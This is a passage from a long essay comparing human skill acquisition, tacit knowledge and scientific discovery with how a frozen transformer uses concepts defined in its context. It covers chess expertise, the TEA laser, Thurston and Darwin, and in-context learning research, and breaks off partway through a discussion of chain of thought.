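Compiled rules can be narrow too. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite an experiment in which some people practised working out the output of code in the programming language LISP and others practised writing code to produce a given output. Each group was much better at the task it had practised, although a later study found some transfer to the other task.

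The two theories have different consequences for a model. If Logan is right, fluency is fast access to a store of solved cases, and nothing in his theory obviously prevents that store from being text. His experiment had only 40 correct equations (ten letters, each with four numbers to add), so a model could work them all out once, write them into its context and look them up from then on. If Anderson is right, practice produces something a page of answers lacks, an action that no longer depends on reading the rule.

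Even so, Logan's theory offers only limited support for the view that context may be enough. It explains fluency on problems that someone has already solved, and Logan expected poor transfer to new ones. A list of solved sums would save a model a lot of counting, but discovery requires using the concept where nobody has used it before.

### Four chunks and how experts get round them

Chase and Simon used estimates of five to seven chunks for the capacity of short-term memory. Many psychologists now put the limit at about four. Both estimates are lower than the ten or so objects that *Prosaic Continual Learning* says people can hold.

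Using a stated definition can fill all four places. Someone who works out ((1◇1)◇0)◇1 in her head has to remember to double, remember to add, keep the running total and keep track of where she is in the chain, which leaves no place for the problem that made her want the answer. If that problem involves a second new operation, she has to drop something. Anderson's geometry students had this trouble. They kept forgetting intermediate results and had to work them out again.

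Chunking and compilation both reduce the load on working memory. Chunking makes several items count as one, and compilation removes the definition from working memory altogether. A person who wants to think about a concept defined in terms of other new concepts, without writing everything down, has little choice but to practise those other concepts until they take up almost no working memory.

Experts also learn to use long-term memory as extra working space. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed this in 1995 and called it long-term working memory. Delaney explains that experts link each new item to things they already know well and attach cues they can later reproduce to retrieve it. Chess players interrupted by another task lose very little of what they were thinking about, which would be hard to explain if they held it all in a short-term store.

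The skill does not automatically extend to a new notation. The memorist Rajan, who had trained on long strings of digits, tried to memorise strings made from ten arbitrary symbols such as @ and #. After eight sessions he could recall 26 symbols at a time, but Delaney notes that he first had to practise turning symbols into digits until he was fast enough for his old methods to work.

In long-term working memory theory, experts learn ways of encoding information, while in template theory they learn structures with slots to fill. Delaney suggests that both may be needed, and criticizes Ericsson and Kintsch's account of long-term working memory as a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes too vague to test. In both theories, experts' extra memory capacity comes from years in one field and helps mainly in that field.

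### From working memory to the context window

A context window of a million tokens has far more room than human working memory, so a model may not need to practise definitions to save room, as people do. But chess is good evidence that practice does more than save room. The board stores the position for both players, and a beginner could keep the rules open beside her and still be no threat to a master. Players do use working memory to imagine future positions, but de Groot found that masters differed from weaker players in which moves they thought of, and not in any obvious way in how far ahead they looked.

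Chase and Simon also had players copy a position that stayed in view, looking at it as often as they liked. The master was still faster. When he looked back at the original between two pieces, he took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 for the beginner, though he took in no more pieces per glance. His advantage was modest, but it remained even though the task required no chess thinking and hardly any memory.

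People can also learn to memorize chess positions without learning to play well. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned in 50 hours to memorize positions. This helped her put pieces back on a board but didn't help her play. In Gobet and Jackson's *In Search of Templates* (2001), two near-beginners practised memorizing positions for fifteen sessions, and both their recall and the size of their chunks grew steadily. So practice at memorizing can produce larger chunks on its own. Lepori and colleagues found a similar gap in models between holding a structure and using it.

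Practice at the real task seems to teach people what is relevant. A physics novice notices the pulley in a problem, while an expert recognizes a problem about forces. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, which applies template theory to chess, suggests that templates let a player search through kinds of position as well as individual moves.

Recognition matters more as the number of new concepts grows. Suppose a textbook introduces 200 concepts and a problem requires the right three. There are 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible triples. Someone who sees at a glance which three to use can ignore nearly all of these. A model without that ability could try combinations much faster than a person, and more computation would help, but each additional concept a problem requires multiplies the number of combinations again. In practice, even a rough sense of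 relevance would remove most of the candidates. How much this helps depends on how well the model can judge relevance when the concepts are new.

Recognition can also mislead. Delaney cites experiments in which chess masters could not get past the first pattern a position brought to mind. A reasoner who went back to the definitions might do better in such cases, and would be less likely to apply an old habit, such as moving the brackets in a chain, to a new operation like ◇.

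None of this shows that a model's weights must change before it can tell what is relevant to a new concept. It learned to do this for old concepts in training, and might apply that ability to a new concept that resembles them. The chess results suggest that the ability helps much less as the resemblance decreases, since the experts' advantage shrinks from five pieces on real boards to one on random boards. But the comparison is imperfect because a new science, unlike a random board, has plenty of deeper structure, and a good textbook points it out.

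The human experiments cannot separate practice from lasting change, because a person's brain changes a little each time she works out E + 5. Experimenters cannot keep her brain fixed for twelve sessions, let her consult everything she has written so far, and see whether the line relating response time to the number added still flattens. They can run a test like this on a model by keeping its weights fixed, adding solved problems to its context, and measuring how much reasoning it needs for the next one.

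## Whether human discovery depends on tacit skill

Experiments on chess and alphabet arithmetic show how people become fluent, but their participants made no discoveries. The argument for weights also depends on its second premise, that building on a new concept requires fluency with it. Most of the evidence for this comes from researchers who studied scientists at work and from scientists who described their own thinking. Both groups often appeal to tacit knowledge, which people demonstrate in what they do but can't fully put into words.

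### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He later summed this up as the idea that we can know more than we can tell.

Polanyi's explanation concerns attention. Someone reading a letter attends to its meaning and relies on the shapes of the words. If she starts to study the shapes, she loses the meaning. Polanyi argued that, in general, people can describe what they attend to but are unsure about what they rely on while attending to it. On this view, a person who is still thinking about the definition of ◇ can't yet use ◇ to think about another problem. Anderson's theory leads to a similar result, but he attributes it to the small size of working memory. A long context window would fix that limit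 but not Polanyi's, although it is unclear whether a transformer has Polanyi's limit at all, since its layers process the definition and the problem together.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar ideas against the AI programs of his day, which worked from stored rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts have met so many situations that they see what to do without rules. Experts pressed for their rules recite ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. The brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and Kaplan more than held his own.

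This is good evidence that Kaplan wasn't consciously consulting rules, but his brain could still have contained some, because Anderson's compiled rules would also work without conscious effort. A language model is also not the kind of program Dreyfus attacked, since nobody wrote its skills down as rules. Dreyfus's argument now works better as support for Byrnes's side of the dispute, because it gives a reason to think that a definition in a prompt gives a model only the beginner's version of a concept.

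### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in working laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. The hard part was making electricity spread evenly through the gas instead of arcing across it. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. He heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had "all the particulars" but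 had never built a laser, and both failed.

The written instructions often left out mundane details. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, making its inductance too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode.

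The opposite mistake happened with the electrodes of a later version. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible to do. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

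"Keep the wire short" and "a banister rail will do" are easy to put into words, but the people writing the instructions did not know that these things mattered. They also left some things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always reveals enough to prove that you have done the work and never enough for a rival to repeat it. Other scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failure of the written sources is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that some knowledge cannot be put into words. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American laboratory was trying to build a laser from this article, but its staff had begun by telephoning the article's writers, and changed the electrode material after the call.

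A second case took much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western physicists repeated certain Russian measurements of sapphire only in 1999, some 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that was not passed on. The two sides also mistrusted each other a good deal. An editorial in Nature, *A little knowledge* (2014), called the significance of tacit knowledge moot.

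Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, count the bodily skill of building and handling equipment among the crucial kinds of tacit knowledge. A language model has no hands, wherever its concepts are stored, so this skill has little bearing on the choice between weights and context.

But Collins meant his argument to cover pure theory as well. He says a person could sensibly claim to have learned to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not to have learned to use symbols in a particular week. The rules for equations ("change side, change sign") are short and explicit, but they work only for someone who already knows countless things about how people use an *x*, such as that it means the same in chalk as in print. A trained model already has that sort of background knowledge.

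Collins had no comparable study of theorists and conceded that lasers were an unusually favourable case. Other surveys suggested that theorists believed they got little information outside formal channels. He replied that people can fail to notice where their knowledge comes from. This is true, but it makes his claim hard to test.

### Mathematicians on their own understanding

Mathematics is a closer comparison with language models, because it needs no apparatus and most of its results exist as text. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, has described three stages of mathematical education, which Daly (2016), in *Computational Math and Terence Tao's three stages of mathematics*, reproduces:

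- In the pre-rigorous stage, students work from examples and loose ideas. They think of calculus in terms of slopes and areas.
- In the rigorous stage, they redo the subject with exact definitions, and learn to manipulate abstract objects without worrying much about what they mean.
- In the post-rigorous stage, which usually starts late in graduate school, they go back to intuition with the theory behind it. They can calculate quickly by analogy and turn the result into a rigorous argument when they need to.

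Unlike Dreyfus's experts, who no longer rely on rules, Tao's can return to the definition at any time and use it to check their hunches. In *On requests for career advice*, an older page for students, Tao says that rigour should destroy only bad intuition. He also describes learning difficult results through an efficient mental shorthand that leaves room for more material, which sounds a lot like a mathematician's experience of chunking and compilation.

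William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued that published proofs leave out much of what mathematicians understand. *On proof and progress in mathematics* lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, and as what one sees when looking at a curve under an ever stronger microscope. Thurston had practised each one and worked to reconcile it with the others. The differences between them start to disappear once somebody translates them into exact definitions. Similarly, "double the left number and add the right" and "append a binary digit" can lead to the same formula for the operation ◇, but suggest different things to try.

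Thurston says that two specialists in a subfield can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the written paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, which other specialists need hours or days to read. People outside the subfield may not be able to follow it at all. In the late 1970s he was developing a new approach to three-dimensional spaces, and he sent notes on it to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers typically replied that the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, while other parts took analysts two minutes and topologists an hour.

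This supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one. The notes did not contain everything, but a seminar that spent three weeks on a section could recover a lot from them. The readers' brains were changing during those weeks, though, and they could talk to one another. Thurston also limits his claim somewhat. He worked in geometry, and had the impression that in more algebraic fields documents come much closer to capturing mathematicians' working knowledge of the subject.

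Tao's and Thurston's accounts are testimony, and nobody has measured the processes they describe. Hanna and Larvor warn in *As Thurston Says?* against treating quotations from famous mathematicians as descriptions of how mathematics works. Thurston also had a reason to rank understanding above the written record, because he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of mathematicians claiming results before publishing full proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they called him a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience.

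Mathematicians disagree even on questions that seem much more technical, such as whether a proof is valid. Hanna and Larvor describe a survey in which 109 mathematicians judged a short proof from elementary calculus, and 29 called it valid while 80 called it invalid. Two medallists are therefore unlikely to speak for the whole profession on something as private as intuition.

There is also some evidence that a proof can come before anyone understands it. In a 2026 talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Tao said that large models can often produce candidate proofs or crucial ideas, but that people then have trouble evaluating and explaining them. Proving a theorem may not require the kind of understanding that Thurston valued, at least at first. It is much less certain that a long programme of new theory could continue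 without it.

### When a hunch deserves trust

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery in the age of AI, calls the gut feeling that something is true a "vibe" and asks how mathematicians could make proof by vibe reliable. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had expected to disagree, came up with a general answer to when such feelings are worth trusting. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He continued to feel sure even after results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

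Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The cues a person can notice must have a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn that relation through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks does not. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right. Lee's hunches often convince him before he can prove them, but one would need a record of all of them, including those he has forgotten because they were wrong, to know how often these hunches are right.

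Research at the edge of a science meets the two conditions only partly. A mathematician who tries an idea on small cases gets excellent feedback, because a single counterexample refutes the idea. Tao advises people to work on simpler problems for a long time before attempting a famous one, which gives them a lot of such feedback. But finding out whether a new concept is worth having can take twenty years, so nobody gets that feedback often enough to train an intuition on it. Thurston proved his conjecture for one large class of spaces after two or three years, but Grigori Perelman's proof of the whole conjecture came only in 2002 and 2003.

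The laser builders had the opposite problem. They found out quickly whether a laser worked, but the cues were poor. One scientist told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his device worked.

People can sometimes turn even good intuition into text. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When asked how, the nurses at first could not explain. Researchers then took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague later confirmed these findings with nurses from a second hospital and based a training programme on the findings.

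If intuition depends on regular cues, there are cues for an investigator to find and write down, though this may take skilled interviewing. A list of cues is not the same as the ability to weigh them at a bedside, but being able to write one weakens Lee's point about files, since knowledge that a worker can't put into words today may be in a manual next year.

Written rules sometimes work better than intuition. In a study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose how many cases an experiment needed. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given better answers.

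### When expertise gets in the way

Fluency can also keep an expert from finding a better idea. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) describe asking expert chess players to find the shortest route to checkmate in a position with two solutions. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a sequence that all good players know. The other took three moves and was much less familiar. The players quickly noticed the five-move solution and then failed to find the shorter one. Their eye movements showed that they missed it because they kept looking at squares that mattered for the first solution, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

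The three-move solution was not too difficult for them. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, players found it on an almost identical board where one bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate. In related experiments, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Inflexibility of Experts* found that the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. However, greater expertise also helped, since the strongest experts were the least affected.

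Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested the limits of this effect with 17 experts and 17 novices in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, though some experts turned their attention elsewhere and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. If scientists behave similarly, they should find it harder to think of alternatives to a theory that works fairly well than to one that plainly fails.

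Jennifer Wiley (1998) found the same kind of interference outside chess. She gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with each. For *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, the answer is *glass*, but a baseball fan is likely to think of home plate and get stuck on *home*. On misleading problems like this, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little.

Both experiments use puzzles designed to mislead experts, so they don't measure how often expertise hurts in real research. They do show that fluency in old concepts can make a problem harder to solve.

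### The first use of a new concept

A simpler objection to the second premise is that whoever invents a concept has not yet practised it, so the first use of it can't depend on fluency with it. If every step of a discovery required fluency in every concept involved, nobody could introduce a new one.

Charles Darwin's notebooks are a good test of this because he wrote down his ideas as he had them. In his first notebook on the origin of species, which he opened in July 1837, he drew a branching tree of descent and tried out a theory of simple living "monads" with limited lifespans, which he later dropped. At the end of September 1838 he read Malthus on population and wrote a passage on how the pressure of numbers forces the fittest forms into gaps in nature. Howard Gruber, a psychologist who studied the notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974), saw the discovery of natural selection as a much slower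 process than in the common account, which often dates it to this passage. Pieces of the idea appear in earlier entries, and Darwin did not treat the Malthus passage as a breakthrough but went on to write about the sexual curiosity of monkeys the next day.

So Darwin could state the concept before he was fluent with it. He had written down observations, other people's reports, questions and half-formed theories, including some he had abandoned. He worked on these notes with habits he had formed earlier, by collecting and comparing specimens for nearly five years on the *Beagle* and by learning from Charles Lyell's geology to explain large changes by small causes acting over a long time. Variation, inheritance and overpopulation were also familiar ideas, and only the way he combined them was new.

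Darwin became fluent in natural selection later. He wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842 and a much longer essay in 1844, and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By then he was applying the theory to instincts, embryos and the distribution of island species. We can't tell from the notebooks whether he needed those years of practice to do this or could have done it by rereading a page of notes each time, because his memory was changing along with his notes.

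The TEA laser is an even clearer case of people using something new before they were fluent with it. Its inventors worked by trial and error while others assured them that the principle could not work. They improved the laser by accident when they added a row of wires to disturb the electric field, and the discharge improved for reasons different from the ones they had in mind. They had no practice with the new device and misunderstood how it worked, but they were experienced in the electrical craft around it, which one of them compared to the "black art" of building radar transmitters.

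Thurston's case is a little different because he built up an intuition for the relevant spaces over several years, starting as an undergraduate, before he made his conjecture. A defender of the second premise could say that he was practising the new concept before he stated it. That is possible, but he reports practising hyperbolic geometry, which was already well established, and he reached his new conjecture from it.

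In all three cases, the discoverers were fluent in old concepts before they began. None of the cases suggests that people must be fluent in the new concept before they start, and the laser case contradicts it. People seem to become fluent in a new concept by using it, and that fluency probably matters most when they want to build the next concept on it. The evidence about this later stage is weaker, because it consists mostly of testimony and histories in which practice, notes and colleagues all helped at once.

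The second premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Developing a new concept extensively requires fluency with it, but the discoverer can acquire that fluency along the way. A frozen model meets the requirement about old concepts because it learned them in training. It could also start using a new concept as the laser's inventors did, by trying things and recording what happened. To develop an idea as far as Darwin had developed his by 1859, it would have to get from its context whatever he got from twenty years of working with his.

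## How a transformer represents a concept defined in its prompt

A frozen model uses a definition in its context through attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each time the newly defined term appears, attention has to retrieve information about it from the definition. A term learned in training doesn't need this retrieval, because the weights respond to it wherever it appears.

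### Following ◇ through the layers

Suppose a prompt defines a◇b as 2a + b and later asks for 3◇4. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on which token it is. The vectors for 3, 4 and + reflect a great deal of training, but the vector for ◇ reflects little more than that it is an unusual symbol. It would be the same if the prompt had defined a◇b as 5a − b.

In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value from the numbers that represent each token. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the tokens before it, then adds in the values of those that match best. For the ◇ in 3◇4, the best matches should be the ◇ in the definition and the tokens just after it. Attention heads work in parallel within each layer, and some, called induction heads, specialise in finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

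After attention, each layer passes every token's numbers separately through a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Once the numbers for ◇ encode something like "double the left number and add the right one", the MLPs and attention heads of later layers can fetch the 3 and the 4 and do the arithmetic. Real models spread this work over many heads. They also do some of it at the definition's tokens, where they can't use the question because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens.

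The + sign has a meaning from the first layer, while a symbol defined in the prompt, such as ◇, always gets its meaning a few layers later. This delay hardly matters for a single sum, but it matters more when the result feeds into a second new concept, and then a third.

The part of a model's internal state that carries a task can be small. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama-3-8B some prompts whose examples all showed the same relation between facts, and others whose examples were inconsistent. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from a run with consistent examples into a run with inconsistent ones. Copying a part with only 68 to 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything else restored none. When they inserted the part for a different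 relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. Because these were relations between well-known facts, the examples probably only had to select a concept that the weights already contained.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

In a mathematical sense, a context does change a model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer reading a context gives exactly the same output as one that reads no context but has certain weights altered.

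Take one token in one layer. Let a be the output of attention for that token without the context, a′ its output with the context, and W the first table of weights in the MLP. With the context, the MLP starts by computing Wa′. It would get the same result from a if W changed to W + ΔW, where

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Adding Wa then gives Wa′.

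For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and suppose the context changes the output of attention from a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 1). Then a′ − a = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1. The rows of ΔW are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the rows of W + ΔW are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), as required. An input at right angles to a, such as (0, 1), gives the same output as before. ΔW is a rank-one matrix, and Dherin and colleagues showed that it is the smallest change to W that has the required effect.

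For several reasons, this does not settle the dispute, even though a context that amounts to a change of weights might seem able to do whatever training does.

The change in weights is different for every token. Suppose the same context moves another token's output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The weights altered for the first token leave (0, 1) unchanged, so this token needs its own ΔW. One fixed table of weights, with both rows equal to (1, 1), would work for both tokens, but it would also send (1, 1) to (2, 2), regardless of what the context would have done with that input. Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed change of weights can exactly reproduce a context's effect.

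ΔW also depends on a′, which is computed by applying the model's fixed attention weights to the context. The formula redescribes that computation and gives the model no new ability. The equivalence holds for any weights, including those of an untrained transformer with random weights, which learns nothing useful from a textbook in its context.

The experiments in *Learning without training* are more informative than the equivalence itself, though they only involve fitting linear functions to a few examples. As a trained transformer read more examples, its implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error similarly. Dherin and colleagues also replaced a context with one fixed weight change, calculated from up to 100 sample queries. This replacement was approximate, but became more accurate on new queries as the number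 of samples grew. Reading and training can therefore have similar effects on simple tasks, but a new science is much more complex than a linear function.

### How much learning fits in a forward pass

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had already made a more specific comparison with training. They showed that a simplified form of attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

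Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the model must predict what goes with 3. Gradient descent could fit y = wx to these examples, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first step adds 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 to w, so the prediction for 3 is 3. Attention can make the same prediction without storing w. It multiplies each example's input by the query, 3, to measure how well they match, and uses the result to weight that example's answer. Adding the weighted answers and scaling by 0.1 gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

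The right answer is 6, so the first step removes half the error. Each further step halves the remaining error, giving predictions of 4.5, 5.25 and so on. But each step starts from the result of the one before, so it needs another layer. A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* concluded that the number of steps in one forward pass can't grow much beyond the number of layers, however long the context is. A model with a hundred layers might take about a hundred steps, while the deep Q network that Byrnes wants a transformer to imitate changes its weights a million times. Byrnes himself cites von Oswald's work when he grants that models can imitate a few steps.

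Michael Laskin and colleagues tried to train a transformer to do more of its learning in context. For *In-context reinforcement learning with algorithm distillation*, they trained it on records of another program improving at a family of tasks by trial and error. They reported that the transformer then improved by trial and error on new tasks from the family while its weights stayed frozen.

Byrnes calls the paper misleading and thinks that work of this kind confuses learning from a teacher with learning how to learn from one. He imagines watching a friend spend an hour and 20 attempts working out how to beat a video game boss, then beating it himself on the second attempt. He would have learned how to beat that boss, which is much less impressive than learning how to work out a boss's weak point. As a simple test, he suggests ending the training records well before the teacher reaches its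 best performance and checking whether the student does better than anything it saw.

A reader replied with a graph from another paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, but later agreed that the graph did not show this. The reader's other example, a system called OmniRL, learned from artificially generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones, but it did no better than decent programs trained directly on the new tasks. Byrnes concluded that nobody has shown in-context reinforcement learning "in the sense that matters". He may be right, but he argues mostly that researchers with such a result would have advertised it, and the lack of a reported result is weaker evidence than a failed experiment.

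### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, introduced the hidden-grid task that Lepori and colleagues later used. Each square of a grid holds a word, and the model reads only the words visited on a random walk across the grid. As the walk grew longer, the model's internal representation of each word moved away from the word's ordinary meaning, and the representations of words on neighbouring squares became more alike.

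Dirichlet energy measures how closely the arrangement of words inside the model matches the grid. It is the sum of the squared distances between the model's representations of words that are neighbours on the grid, and a low value means that the arrangements match. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs of words makes different cases comparable. For example, suppose the representations of four words on a two-by-two grid sit at the matching corners of a square with sides of length 1. The four neighbouring pairs contribute 4 and the two diagonal pairs another 4, so the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. If two neighbouring words swap corners, the ratio rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

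A model might do this by remembering which words followed which. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each square of a hidden four-by-four grid could produce any of four words, and the walk through the grid left out certain transitions. The model still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring squares, including across transitions it had never seen, so it had inferred some of the grid's structure.

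Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a structure. In their first experiment, four open models had to continue a walk on the grid. When the walk began the model's own reply, the next word was reliably a legal neighbour. When the same walk came in the user's message, the models did much worse, although only a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models' internal numbers reflected the grid equally well in both cases, so the models had represented the structure but failed to use it a few tokens later.

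In their second experiment, models had to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples. The open models' accuracy of about 40% on a four-by-four grid was hardly better than guessing. For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would succeed 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt listed six of the eight possible pairs. These pairs cover 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so a model that guessed among the three words not yet mentioned would also be right one time in three. Nothing shows that the models did this, but 40% accuracy is poor evidence that they used the grid.

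The numbers representing the words also matched the grid less well in the list of examples than in the walk, so the grid's structure had not fully carried over to where the model needed it. Longer walks didn't help, but listing the coordinates did, which suggests that the models could often have applied the rule if they had had access to the grid.

Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models from 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could write a chain of thought before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even though most of the models could continue a walk on a grid reasonably well. When the prompt stated the coordinates, both Gemini models got nearly everything right. They could also often say that a walk came from a four-by-four grid, but the graders did not check whether they had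 put the words in the right squares.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the results without training by putting up to 32 solved problems in the prompt before the real one. Each solved problem had its own walk and its own arrangement of words. This raised accuracy in nine models from seven families, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Accuracy rose even when the solved problems came from a grid of a different shape.

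The solved problems moved the new grid's representation to a different part of the models' internal numbers but did not improve it. Erasing the representation there damaged the answers more than erasing it had before, which suggests that the models now relied on it more. Matsutani and colleagues warn that some of the gain probably comes from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. Still, a frozen model may be able to start using a structure that it already represents. This is harder to apply to discovery, because somebody has to supply solved problems with correct answers. A pioneer has none from the new field, though problems from older fields might work if the skill carries over that far.

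### Using a concept and stating it

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by using a pattern they can't state. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, made up 48 concepts of the kind "at least two of these three attributes have the right level". They gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a concept, enough to rule out every alternative. The models often classified new cases correctly but rarely stated the whole concept correctly. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and make the conditions too broad. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help.

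This looks like tacit knowledge, and the models got it from their context alone. The results are some evidence against Lee's doubts about hunches in frozen models, but they would be stronger evidence if it were clear that the models had the right concept and merely failed to express it. A rule with an extra condition or two can still classify most cases correctly, so the models may have accurately stated the slightly wrong rule they were using.

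In the experiments by Lepori and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the hard part was turning examples into an explicit statement. With the grids, the models did much better once somebody else had written the statement. These failures are only weak evidence about Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a model reads a finished book, because a textbook states its concepts outright. They are more relevant to a discoverer, who has to find words for a pattern that nobody has described.

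### Why a meaning can arrive too late

A finished textbook in the prompt raises a different difficulty, because a transformer runs its layers in order. Layer 10 can use only the outputs of layers 1 to 9, for both the current token and earlier ones. If a model with 30 layers needs 20 of them to work out what a new term means, only ten are left to use that meaning, and the weights that hold the relevant knowledge could be in a layer that has already run.

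Eden Biran and colleagues studied this problem in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using two-step questions. To name the mother of *Emma*'s author, a model must first identify Jane Austen and then recall a fact about her. If it identifies her too late, it has already passed the layers where it could have recalled that fact. Lepori and colleagues suggest that feeding meanings back into earlier layers, as Biran's group did, might also partly fix the failures on grids.

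New concepts add more steps of this kind. Suppose a prompt defines two more operations on top of ◇:

a◆b = (a◇b)◇b

a★b = (a◆b)◆b

To work out 3★1 in a single forward pass, a model must look up the definitions of ★, ◆ and ◇ in turn, and apply ◇ four times in a row. If the operator were +, it could start calculating in the first layers.

Byrnes's best argument that context is not enough rests on this limit. In the comments under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. He says linear algebra is a mass of interrelated concepts, and a typical sentence connects one unfamiliar idea with another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires already knowing something about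 matrices and matrix multiplication. He thinks that understanding the subject takes more successive steps than fit in a forward pass, and that the model has to start from scratch at every token.

A person with the same books would also find them unintelligible at first, but her brain would change as she studied. After a few weeks she could understand sentences that had meant nothing to her and build on them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though he acknowledges that nobody has done the experiment.

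### What writing things down changes

One of Byrnes's readers argued at length that a chain of thought removes this limit, because each pass can read earlier results from the first layer on. To compute 3★1, a model could write 3◇1 = 7, 7◇1 = 15, 15◇1 = 31 and 31◇1 = 63, applying ◇ at most once per pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle perform up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

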